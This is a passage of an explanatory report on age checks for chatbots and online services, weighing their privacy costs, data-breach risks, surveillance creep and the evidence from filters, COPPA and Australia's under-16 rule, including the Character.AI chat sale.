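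Lavermicocca and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may only want to stop casual access. They answer that adults still lose privacy, and that a check which is easy to get past may not protect enough children to justify this. The objection is much stronger against an ID check than against a birthdate on a phone, because a control that some children get past can still be worth having if it burdens everyone else very little.

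For chatbots, a check could stop most children and still miss many of those at greatest risk. A 12-year-old who tries a companion app out of curiosity may give up at the first obstacle. A teenager who has talked to the same character every night for months has a much stronger reason to find a way back, and she may be the one who most needs protection.

Even a perfect check would prevent only part of the harm. BMG found that 51% of children who had got round a check said they had seen harmful material afterwards. But they often saw the same kind of material elsewhere. Among those who had recently seen content about self-harm, 16% had seen it only after getting round a check, compared with 35% for explicit sexual content. These figures are based on children's own accounts of what they saw across the internet, so the shares for chatbots could be quite different.

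BMG also asked the children who had got round checks what might discourage them. The most common answer, at 44%, was a check that was harder to beat or seemed more accurate, while 39% chose an alert to their parents. An alert could deter a child even if the check could be beaten, unless her parents had helped her get round it.

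## What does each control reveal about its users, and to whom?

Every control needs some information about the user, but the amount and the recipients differ. An age signal gives an app the user's age bracket, while a document check can give an outside company the user's name and face. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, so it matters whether anyone can connect the information a control collects to their conversations.

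| Control | Data | Who holds it | For how long | What someone could link to the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device signal | Birthdate or age entered at set-up, which the app receives as a bracket | Apple or Google holds the age, and the chatbot company gets the bracket | Normally as long as the device account exists; the chatbot company sets its own period for the bracket | The bracket, and the birthdate if the company sees the bracket change |
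| Provider's age inference (OpenAI) | Stated age, topics of conversation, hours of use, age of the account | The chatbot company | Depends on the company's general privacy policy | The predicted age, which belongs to the same account as the conversations |
| Document check (OpenAI, through Persona) | Photo of an ID, a selfie or both | Persona holds the images, and OpenAI gets a birthdate or an age prediction | Up to seven days at Persona; OpenAI's privacy policy covers the rest | The birthdate, and the name and face if someone combined both companies' records |
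| Zero-knowledge credential | Proof of identity, shown once to the issuer | A bank or government agency, and the user's phone | The issuer often has the record already; the phone keeps the credential until it expires or the user deletes it | Only "over 18", unless the account, payment or internet address identifies the user |

### What an age bracket gives away

An age bracket can help a company recognise a device even when nobody has logged in. Fingerprinting software combines details such as a phone's model, language and time zone until few other devices match. Winecoff and Cooper point out that an age bracket adds another detail. Suppose 1,000 phones look identical to an app, and 900 belong to adults and 40 to children aged 13 to 15. The bracket narrows an adult down to one of 900 people, but a 14-year-old to one of 40. Wherever children are a minority, the bracket makes them easier to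 single out than adults.

A change of bracket reveals much more. Alabama limits routine checks because an app that checked every day could detect a user's birthday. It would also learn the birth year. If the girl was born on 3 May 2012, her bracket changes from "13 to 15" to "16 to 17" on 3 May 2028, her 16th birthday. If the app checked once a year, it could only narrow her date of birth to a 12-month period.

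Zero-knowledge proofs don't fully solve this problem. Alexis Hancock, director of engineering at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, gave Transformer a similar example, in which someone who was under 18 when a company checked last week now proves to it that she is over 18. The proof hides her birthdate, but if she uses the same account both times, the company can work out that she has just turned 18. Hancock objects that no rules stop the company from adding this to a profile of her.

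Winecoff and Cooper would therefore have operating systems send the age signal only when an app requests it, and would oblige them to do so only for apps that the law requires to act on it. They cite research showing that apps aimed at teenagers often collect especially large amounts of data, and that developers often collect data that their privacy policies don't mention. California's Act instead requires app developers in general to request the user's age bracket. The developer of a calculator app would then learn that a user is between 13 and 15, despite having no reason to treat her differently.

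### Does age inference collect anything new?

A chatbot company has to process the girl's messages to answer them, and it usually stores them so that she can return to a conversation. On this view, estimating her age from the same data requires little new collection. It doesn't require a camera, a document or sharing data with another company. Lueks and colleagues accept that inference can work with information a platform already has, and they rate its side effects as somewhat less serious than those of document checks.

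A company can use data it already holds in new ways. OpenAI updates its age predictions over time, so its system has to keep analysing how people use their accounts, including the general topics they discuss. This also creates new information, because labelling accounts "probably under 18" gives the company a list of likely children that it didn't have when it only stored their conversations about homework.

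Age inference may also lead companies to collect more about their users. Lueks and colleagues expect it to work better with more data, which gives companies a reason to keep conversations longer and push visitors into creating accounts. The Australian government's trial also counted as age inference some methods that use data from outside the platform's own records, such as electoral enrolment, school year or email history.

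Many people dislike having their age guessed from their online activity, even though they don't have to do anything. In a 2024 Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, only about 16% of adults were comfortable with technology that tracks them for this purpose, far fewer than were comfortable showing an ID. Lueks and colleagues find this somewhat remarkable, because platforms usually reserve the right to track their users for advertising. The respondents may not have known that, or they may object to tracking for either purpose.

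OpenAI predicts users' ages from data it already has. An adult who wants it to stop has to give a selfie or an ID to Persona, an outside company.

### The cost of correcting a mistake

An adult whom OpenAI has mistaken for a teenager must make the same exchange to get the full version back. Age inference spares people from showing documents only if it classifies them correctly.

If Persona asks for an ID, the photo must show the user's full name, date of birth and face, but the user may cover the document number. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days of the check, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. This separation is valuable because someone who broke into OpenAI's systems wouldn't find users' IDs or selfies next to their conversations. But a full date of birth is more than OpenAI needs to unlock the adult version, since "over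 18" would be enough. The date is more useful for a verified 17-year-old, because it lets OpenAI move her account out of the teenage version on her 18th birthday.

A deletion period limits how much a thief can steal at once. If 100,000 people a day sent Persona their documents and it deleted them after seven days, it would hold about 700,000 people's documents at any time. If it never deleted anything, it would hold 36.5 million people's documents after a year. Deleting each image as soon as the check was complete would leave almost nothing to steal. Yoti says it does this with the faces it scans.

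Users cannot confirm that a company keeps such promises. Lavermicocca and colleagues write that most age-checking providers operate without audited guarantees about what they collect, how long they keep it and what they link it to. They describe investigations of age checks on European pornography sites that found selfie videos streamed to outside parties and an age checker under the same corporate control as pornography sites. Other researchers found advertising identifiers and third-party trackers in the software of providers that market themselves as "privacy-first". These findings are a good reason to have an independent auditor check whether Persona keeps its promise, though they don't show that Persona breaks it.

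### When the documents leak

The chat platform Discord disclosed in October 2025 that attackers had breached an outside vendor that handled its customer support. Discord said the breach might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The vendor had been using the photos to review appeals about age, so those affected included users trying to correct a mistake about their age.

A few months earlier, in July 2025, Tea, an app where women share warnings about men they have dated, had leaked about 72,000 images. About 13,000 of them were selfies and IDs that users had submitted to verify their accounts. Tea was checking users' sex, not their age, but an age check that stores the same pictures creates the same risk. Lavermicocca and colleagues cite both incidents, along with the 2024 compromise of an age-verification vendor, as evidence that these checks become attractive targets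 for extortion.

Larger leaks have also occurred. In March 2026, Lueks and colleagues pointed to a report by the news site Cybernews about a leak of identity data that exposed a billion records. In 2016, a breach at FriendFinder Network, which ran dating and pornography sites, exposed more than 412 million accounts. Different designs would have helped in each case:

| Breach | What leaked | What would have prevented or limited it |
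|---|---|---|
| Discord's vendor, 2025 | ID photos of about 70,000 users | Deleting each photo once the appeal was decided, or accepting a digital proof of age instead |
| Tea, 2025 | About 72,000 images, including 13,000 selfies and IDs | Deleting the verification pictures after use, though this wouldn't have protected pictures from posts and messages |
| Identity data, cited in 2026 | A billion records | Credentials stored on users' own phones, so that fewer companies need copies of the data |
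| FriendFinder Network, 2016 | More than 412 million accounts | Keeping fewer details about each account, and for less time |

With double anonymity, thieves could still have taken the ID photos from Discord's vendor if the vendor had stored them, but they wouldn't have learned which service each person was trying to use. This protection matters more for a companion app that offers sexual role-play than for a general-purpose chatbot that a billion people use.

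The FriendFinder breach is a different problem, because the records came from the service itself. Even a perfectly private age check doesn't protect the data that users give a service afterwards, which for a chatbot includes their conversations.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A provider's records can also pass legally to a new owner. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its app, brand and AI models up for sale together with its users' chats. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chats included conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile and internet address.

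The sale also included risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged. This weakens the argument that analysing existing conversations adds little. Character.AI already had the chats, but its scoring created another record, showing which users it had flagged, which a buyer would also get.

Users had reason to expect more privacy. Character.AI's privacy policy said the company didn't sell personal information for money, according to the states that later objected. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office found the policy "ambiguous" because other parts suggested the company could sell at least some chats. The office also noted that when users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it said it would share nothing without their explicit permission.

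The opening bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company created one day before Character.AI selected it. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contract the two companies signed on 16 November. The contract required a court order letting the chats move to the buyer without further consent. Character.AI's assurances there about users' consent and age checks expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that.

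Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the terms or, at minimum, to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). At the states' urging, the court had already ordered the appointment of an independent ombudsman to advise it on users' privacy, according to a statement from Oregon's Department of Justice (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*).

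Smirks and Pangs won the Character.AI auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Under the terms Character.AI announced on 2 December, the buyer gets adults' accounts, characters and chat histories so that those users can keep using the service, but it doesn't get the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. The sale still needed court approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but doesn't mention any binding limit on what the buyer can do with adults' chats.

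Excluding minors' accounts is a real concession, but it depends on Character.AI knowing which accounts belong to minors. If the 14-year-old had signed up as a 19-year-old and the company's age prediction had missed her, her chats would presumably go to the buyer with the adults'. A missed minor can lose her privacy as well as her protection from harmful replies. The announcement also doesn't say what happens to chats that a user who is now 18 wrote at 16, although the states' objection specifically covered chats that users created as minors.

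Removing the accounts may not remove everything the company learned from them. Character.AI discloses that it trains its models on users' interactions, and the models are part of the sale. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) explains that models can retain personal information from their training data and that people can sometimes recover it. Traces of a girl's chats could therefore remain in a model after the chats were deleted. The states also asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had made companies destroy such models. In 2022, for example, the agency required the company formerly known as Weight Watchers to destroy any models it had built with data improperly collected from children under 13.

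Whichever age check Character.AI chose, these conversations would still have been included in the sale. The company could have reduced the data available to sell by deleting old chats or storing them on users' devices, although its models would still have had to process each message.

### Parents as an audience

Parents can also learn things that a child wants to keep private, for example from OpenAI's alerts about self-harm. A parent who receives an app-store request sees which chatbot the child wants before the child has typed anything into it.

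Informing parents may be good for most families, and an alert could save a suicidal teenager's life. But Lueks and colleagues warn that parental controls can harm children who are looking for support they don't want their parents to know about, such as some LGBTQ+ teenagers. In one survey they cite, 44% of parents worried that using controls would invade their child's privacy. An alert limited to serious danger reveals much less than a list of apps or a transcript, but it can still tell a parent something the child had told nobody else.

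### Do checks put adults off?

An adult may avoid a service he is entitled to use because he doesn't want to prove his age. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about an abusive partner or a drug problem has a good reason to hesitate before showing his passport. The Supreme Court considered this concern when it upheld the Texas law on pornography sites in 2025. According to Transformer, the justices were asked whether the age checks would lead to an unacceptable degree of self-censorship among adults, and they found that the checks would not.

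Most of the evidence comes from surveys. In one American survey, two-thirds of respondents weren't comfortable uploading a government ID to a social media company. In a British poll, 37% of adults were willing to prove their age for social media, but only 19% for a dating app. People may be more reluctant when a service is more personal, in which case companion chatbots could face more resistance than search engines or homework tools. The gap may also arise because fewer people want to use a dating app at all.

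Lueks and colleagues caution that what people say in a survey may differ from what they do. Many who dislike the idea of uploading an ID might do it anyway when prompted, and some who approve might give up halfway. No studies appear to measure how many adults stop using a chatbot, or avoid sensitive subjects with it, because of an age check.

The effect probably depends on what happens to people who refuse to show an ID. Adults who can still use a more cautious chatbot have less reason to leave than adults whom a service blocks.

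## Do protective systems come to be used for other purposes?

Protective systems do come to be used for other purposes. In the best-documented cases, this happened because lawmakers publicly widened a rule, not because someone secretly reused the data. Critics of device scanning and identity checks worry about both. They call the gradual change surveillance creep, and some consider it almost inevitable.

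### Why people expect creep

The argument has three premises:

1. A system built for one purpose makes the next purpose cheaper, because someone has already paid for the software and found the suppliers.
2. The next purpose needs less consent. Legislators may have debated the original system for years, but a later use may take only an amendment or a new company policy.
3. Users can't see the change, because the phone or website looks the same afterwards.

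Suppose a scanning system costs $100 million to build and $5 million to adapt. A second use worth $20 million wouldn't justify building the system, but would justify adapting it once it exists. One can object to the second use even if it may be harmless, because people who agreed to the first use never had the same chance to refuse the second.

Winecoff and Cooper call the reuse of age checks for unrelated purposes "mission creep". They distinguish it from "scope creep", in which a system handles more information than it needs because the law doesn't clearly limit what it may collect, keep or pass on. When legislators openly extend age checks to another kind of service, the new use may still require few extra resources, but voters can see it and object.

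### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known child-abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would calculate a short code from each photo's appearance, so that a resized copy would usually produce the same code. It would then compare this code with a list made from known abuse images and attach the encrypted result to the upload. The phone's owner could not read the list or the result. Apple could decrypt the results only after an account reached about 30 matches. Its staff would then look at the pictures and report real cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

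The same method could search for any known picture, not only images of child abuse. If someone added the code for a banned cartoon to the list, phones would find copies of it equally well, and the phones' owners couldn't tell. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, a group of 14 security researchers, makes this objection. It adds that only a policy decision limited the scanning to photos on their way to iCloud, so once the software was on the phone, Apple or a government could extend it to pictures that never left the device. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net, summarises the researchers' view of such scanning as bulk interception spread across every device.

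Apple replied that it would refuse any government demand to add other material. It also said it would use only codes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied, so that no single government could secretly add anything to the list. The second commitment was stronger because an outside auditor could have checked it.

Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The following year, one of its executives told a campaign group that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance, as critics had said. The system never ran, so the case can't show whether it would have come to be used for other purposes, but it does show that a company can withdraw a scanning system before launch if enough people object.

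Apple kept a related feature, Communication Safety, which warns children about nude pictures in their messages. The blog post *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a reader who says this feature is about protecting children from nudity, whereas scanning for abuse images is about catching adults. Because the warning stays on the child's phone, it gives the police no information to use.

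### The EU's message-scanning law

Since 2021, the European Union has let messaging companies scan unencrypted messages for child sexual abuse under a law that legislators described as temporary. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently do so. Legislators first set the law to expire in August 2024, then extended it to 3 April 2026. After it lapsed, they adopted a replacement in July that runs until April 2028. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Commission now want to make the permission permanent.

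There is also a dispute over what companies may look for. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, at least nine countries want companies to be allowed to search for known abuse images, new images and grooming. Each requires a more intrusive technique than the last. Software can find known images by matching them against a list, but finding new ones requires working out what a picture shows, and finding grooming requires interpreting what people write. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and specific suspects. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, adds that Parliament insists on a judge's permission.

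So far, EU message scanning has not been extended to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The Commission's original 2022 proposal included them, and companies would have had to scan them on the phone itself, as Apple had planned to do with photos. Parliament voted to exclude such chats from the interim law (Euronews, *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime*, 2026), and the law adopted in July leaves out apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). In June, negotiators had also provisionally agreed to keep encrypted messages out of the permanent law.

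That agreement is now in doubt. Reuter describes a document leaked on 1 December 2026 in which the Irish Council presidency proposes removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan on users' devices. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have urged the EU to drop untargeted scanning. Negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, though Reuter thought this far from certain. If they fail, the interim law still applies until 2028.

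This expansion happens mostly in public, since elected politicians have to vote for each extension. But the public learned of the proposal on encryption from a leak, a week before the talks were due to end, which left little time to object.

Limits on scanning can also make child abuse harder to detect. Two days before the old law lapsed, child-protection groups warned in IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) that companies would lose the legal clarity they needed to detect and report abuse. The groups consider this uncertainty dangerous and believe a permanent law would end it. The IWF, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse, considers matching known images effective and compatible with privacy.

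The EU rules concern messages between people, so they wouldn't obviously apply to a conversation with a chatbot. Encryption would also protect that conversation less, because the provider normally has to read the user's message to answer it.

### Blocking nude images in the UK

The British government wants phones to do something more like Communication Safety. In June 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer gave technology companies three months to prevent children from sharing nude images.

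Starmer warned big technology companies that they would face legislation, with possible fines and liability for executives, if they did not block nude image sharing, according to Reuters' *UK PM Starmer urges big tech to block nude image sharing* (2026). The deadline passed, and on 9 September the government announced that it would legislate. The law would aim to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026).

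Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* that child-safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts warn that it means scanning. Both can be right, because the phone has to examine every picture it might block but doesn't have to send the results to anyone. If the law requires only blocking, a government that later wanted reports would need Apple and Google to add a way of sending them. That would be much less work than building a detector from scratch, so the law would make reporting easier to introduce, even if nobody intends it today.

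A nudity blocker on a phone would also need a way to tell whether the user is a child. This gives governments another reason to want an age check in the operating system. An age that a parent entered to limit a chatbot might then be used to control the camera too.

### South Korea's real-name rule

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post, in order to reduce abusive and defamatory comments. Users typically entered their name and their resident registration number, which the state assigns to each citizen. The rule first covered sites with several hundred thousand visitors a day, and in 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000. Google responded by turning off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube so that it wouldn't have to verify anyone.

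In July 2011, attackers stole the details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two services run by the same company in South Korea, a country of about 50 million people. In August 2012, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the country's rule requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted. The judges found no clear evidence that the rule had reduced illegal posts. They noted that users had moved to foreign sites, and that the rule restricted anonymous speech and exposed people's data to leaks.

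This history only partly supports the critics of age checks who often cite it. The data theft was a crime, not a new use of the data by the government. The police did use website records to identify people. In 2010, the portal Naver gave them a user's details after the culture minister complained about a video clip that embarrassed him. But the law was meant to make people answerable for their posts, so this use was related to its purpose. The system's long life is stronger evidence. The main rule lasted five years, and a separate real-name rule for comments during election campaigns remained until the court also struck it down in 2021.

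### From pornography to chatbots, phones and VPNs

Age checks have spread a long way from pornography, where many countries began:

| What the check covers | Example | Who widened the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | Germany, since 2002 | Legislators |
| Direct messages and other features | UK, under the Online Safety Act | Companies, to meet broader legal duties |
| Social media accounts | Australia, since December 2025 | Legislators |
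| Open-ended companion chat | Character.AI, since November 2025 | The company |
| Operating systems | California, from January 2027 | Legislators |
| VPNs | Restrictions under consideration in the UK, France and several US states | Nobody yet |

Most of these changes happened in public. The British case is less clear, because Parliament set general duties and companies then decided which features to put behind an age check. Open Rights Group complains in *Sign the open letter to DSIT on regulating age assurance* that people now face checks on Reddit, the social network Bluesky and the dating app Grindr. Voters who supported the Act to keep children away from pornography might not have expected to prove their own age before sending a private message.

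In *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Sonia Livingstone, who studies children and media at the London School of Economics, says platforms want device makers to check ages because the platforms fear legal liability and don't want to put off new users. Winecoff and Cooper attribute much of lawmakers' interest in app stores and operating systems to lobbying, above all by Meta. Checks can therefore spread to every phone even if no government wants to watch people.

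The proposals on VPNs fit the creep argument best. Lawmakers want to restrict VPNs because they help people get round an earlier restriction, not because they show children anything harmful. TechRadar's *The price to pay* quotes an official who called VPNs a "loophole that needs to be closed". If VPN companies had to check ages, adults might have to identify themselves to use a tool that many bought for privacy. AVPA (2026), the age-check industry's trade body, says governments needn't ban VPNs, since websites can look for technical and behavioural signs of a visitor's real location. But websites would then have to monitor their visitors more closely.

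Germany provides some evidence that protective systems don't inevitably come to be used for other purposes. According to Lueks and colleagues, its law has reserved the strictest checks for pornography, extreme violence and similar material for more than 20 years, and permits lighter measures for content that is merely unsuitable for younger teenagers. A recent reform extended duties to operating systems and app stores, but it requires parental controls there rather than proof of identity. German law also requires online services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where this is feasible and reasonable, a rule that opponents of a new check can cite in court.

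### The scientists' statement and the replies

On 2 March 2026, more than 370 security and privacy researchers (soon more than 400) published a joint statement calling for a moratorium on age-assurance technologies until there is solid evidence of their feasibility and effects. The signatories were concerned that people would have to prove their age for routine activities online, far more often than they do offline, and that the infrastructure for this would lend itself to surveillance and profiling. They also argued that the checks would shut out some adults and that children could easily get round them.

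AVPA replied point by point the next day. It mainly complained that the scientists had judged age assurance by its worst designs, in which a central body collects everyone's identity. It argued that double-anonymous designs avoid this. It also rejected a moratorium, because children would remain exposed to harmful material while researchers waited for agreement.

A well-designed system can limit how data is reused. If a chatbot company receives only a cryptographic proof that someone is over 18, it has very little to use for other purposes. But private proofs don't limit how many services can ask for one. They may even increase the number, because lawmakers will find it easier to require a check that seems harmless. Adults could end up needing a credential to read a forum, even if they never have to reveal their identity.

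AVPA also replies that age checks are nothing new in principle, because the internet already has controls against fraud and child-abuse images. This inadvertently supports the creep argument, in which critics predict that each accepted control will be used as a precedent for the next.

Other groups have taken positions between these two or joined the scientists. Informatics Europe's *IE calls for caution on mandatory age assurance for online services* urges policymakers to focus on the sources of harm rather than on users' identity. EFF, the digital-rights group, describes a letter that objects to mandates covering everything from social media and video games to VPNs and basic websites. Biometric Update's *AVPA, academics, advocacy groups trade letters over age assurance tech* includes proposals for independent audits and a separation of roles, so that no single company both checks ages and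 sees what people do afterwards. Those measures wouldn't stop a legislature from extending the checks, but they would make hidden reuse harder.

### When a chat reaches the police

AI companies review some conversations to enforce their own rules, and the same review can lead to a police report. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user who seems to be planning to hurt others, they send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the police. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

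Three weeks later, OpenAI announced an exception for teenagers. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, it would try to contact the parents, and if it couldn't reach them, it would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. OpenAI made this change openly and for an obvious protective purpose, but the change also shows how quickly a company can move such a threshold without a legislative vote.

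The most contested case is OpenAI's decision not to report a user to the police. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June over conversations about gun violence. Employees had discussed whether to alert the police, but the company decided that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent threat. After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for police referrals and would have referred the account under the new ones.

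A lower threshold means reviewers read more innocent people's conversations, though it is hard to criticise OpenAI for responding to eight deaths. Suppose 1,000 of a billion users are planning an attack. If a system detects 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, it produces 900 real warnings and about 100,000 false ones. More than 99% of the people it flags would be harmless, including novelists and people who were merely angry. Human reviewers can discard most of the false warnings, but they have to read the chats to do so.

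Device-side software can also bring in the police. In 2025, a 13-year-old in Florida used a school device to ask ChatGPT how to kill a friend in the middle of class. Gaggle, the school's safety-monitoring program, alerted staff, and the police arrested the boy, who said he had been joking. If the 14-year-old with the school laptop typed something similar, she could face the same consequences regardless of OpenAI's threshold.

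A user can read a company's policy on police reports but can't see whether anyone has opened her conversation, so the premise about visibility largely holds here. This will probably lead some of the people who most need to talk about violent or frightening thoughts to stop doing so.

### Limits in the design and limits on paper

Some safeguards restrict what a company is able to do with data, while others restrict only what it has agreed to do:

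| Safeguard | Example | How the protection could end |
|---|---|---|
| The company never receives the data | A zero-knowledge proof of "over 18" | The service demands a different kind of proof |
| The result stays on the phone | A nudity warning that reports to nobody | A software update adds a report |
| Purpose limit | A promise to use a selfie only for checking age | The company or legislature changes the rule, or someone ignores it |
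| Deletion rule | Persona's promise to delete IDs within seven days | The company changes its policy, or a court orders it to keep the data |
| Expiry date | The EU's interim scanning law | Legislators vote to extend it |

The first two are technical. They can still fail, but only if someone changes the product, which outside researchers might notice. The others are promises, even when a law backs them. Apple's plan combined both kinds. Cryptography would have prevented the company from opening the results below the threshold of matches, but only policy and auditing would have kept other material off the list.

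A court order can prevent a company from keeping a promise about user data. OpenAI normally deletes a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times' copyright case against the company ordered it to keep such conversations as possible evidence, even though the users had no part in the dispute. The order stayed in force until September. The court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

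Legal promises are still worth having because a regulator can punish a company that breaks them, but their value depends on their terms. In February 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission issued a policy to encourage age verification, with conditions on how companies handle the data. According to EPIC's *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance Standards, Leading Orgs Say* (2026), three advocacy groups replied that the policy "sets a weak federal floor" and asked for stronger standards.

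For age checks, designers can often replace a promise not to reuse data with a technical limit. They can do this much less often for conversations, because the company's servers have to process them. The girl's protection against reuse of her chats therefore depends mainly on what the company and the law allow.

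## What did earlier rules for online platforms achieve?

Earlier rules usually reduced the use of services that obeyed them, but they reduced total use much less. Some people moved to services that ignored the rules, and others hid their location with a VPN. In Australia, many children kept their accounts because nobody asked how old they were. Very few studies have measured whether children came to less harm.

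### Filters on the home network

Home internet filters are the device-side control with the best evidence. In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, Przybylski and Nash compared teenagers whose parents used filters with those whose parents didn't. Their first study used interviews from 2010 with 13,176 pairs of parents and children in Europe and Turkey. The children, aged 11 to 16, wrote down their answers to questions about sexual material and sealed them in an envelope. About 23% of those without a filter had seen such material online in the past year, compared with 16% of those with one.

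The researchers converted this gap into the number of households that would have to install a filter to protect one child:

households per child protected = 1 ÷ (0.232 − 0.165) ≈ 15

For violent sexual material, which few of the children had seen, the number was 77. Przybylski and Nash judged the effect too small to matter in practice because they had looked for a number below 10, a benchmark from medicine. Parents might disagree, since a free filter that protects one child in 15 could seem worth having. But filters also block harmless pages, including health information that some gay and transgender teenagers can't easily get elsewhere.

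The second study was a stricter test because the researchers published their analysis plan before collecting data from 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their parents. By then, filters were on by default for new broadband customers, and nearly half of the parents said they used them. This time, teenagers whose parents used a filter were as likely as the others to have seen sexual material in the previous six months (about 39% in both groups), and more likely to have seen violent pornography (14% compared with 7%).

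Filters probably don't lead teenagers to violent pornography. Some parents may have installed a filter because they had already found something on their child's phone. This comparison can't separate cause from effect, so it could also hide a real benefit. The answers also don't show how often the teenagers saw the material, or whether they saw it on a friend's phone, where a home filter has no effect. Przybylski and Nash call for randomised trials.

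An earlier paper by the same pair came closer to measuring harm by asking British 12- to 15-year-olds about unpleasant experiences online. It found that home filters didn't make these experiences less likely, according to the University of Sydney's *Internet Filtering*. Apple's and Google's age signals are too new for anyone to have studied them this way.

### COPPA and the false birthdate

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) took effect in 2000. It lets companies admit children under 13 with their parents' consent, but many set a minimum age of 13 instead. They usually checked age by asking users to type in their birthdate.

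danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai and colleagues studied the result in *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (2011). They surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. More than a third said their child had joined Facebook before turning 13, and about two-thirds of those parents had helped create the account. Most parents in the survey, 78%, thought there were circumstances in which it was acceptable for a child to break a service's age limit.

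The survey relied on parents' own reports, so it missed accounts they didn't know about. It also can't show how many children would have joined if Facebook had asked for parental consent instead. But it shows that a law meant to give parents more control led many of them to help their children lie about their age.

A false birthdate can also remove protections years later. Suppose a girl joins at 10 by claiming to be 13. When she is 15, the company's records will list her as 18, and she will lose any protections for teenagers three years early. A chatbot company that relies on stated ages has the same problem.

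### Australia's rule for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. This is a provider-side control, since each platform chooses how to find underage users and removes their accounts itself. Platforms that don't comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty.

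Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* (2026) reports that the platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, and more than 300,000 others by March 2026. These totals are a poor measure of how many children left, because one child can have accounts on several platforms and can open new ones.

Surveys give a better idea. The regulator, eSafety, surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children before the rule took effect, and about 1,000 of them again three months later. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform. The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* gives figures for use, which doesn't always require an account. In two smaller surveys of teenagers, Barnes, Hall and colleagues followed 408 (*Assessing early effects of Australia’s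 Social Media Minimum Age Act*, 2026), and Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues questioned 507 (*Why Bans Fail*, 2026).

| Study | Measure | Comparison | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | Children aged 10 to 15 with an account | 52.4% before the rule | 42.1% |
| eSafety, as reported by The Next Web | Young people using social media | 86% before the rule | 81% |
| Barnes and colleagues | 14- and 15-year-olds using social media daily | 78% before the rule | 69% |
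| Bursztyn and colleagues | 14- and 15-year-olds who used a restricted platform in the past week | 87% of Australians aged 16 to 18 | 64% |

All four comparisons point to a modest fall, and all show that many children remained on social media despite the rule. They rely on what people told researchers, but Bursztyn and colleagues checked for lying with a method that hides individual answers while giving a group total. This method produced almost the same figure, 64%.

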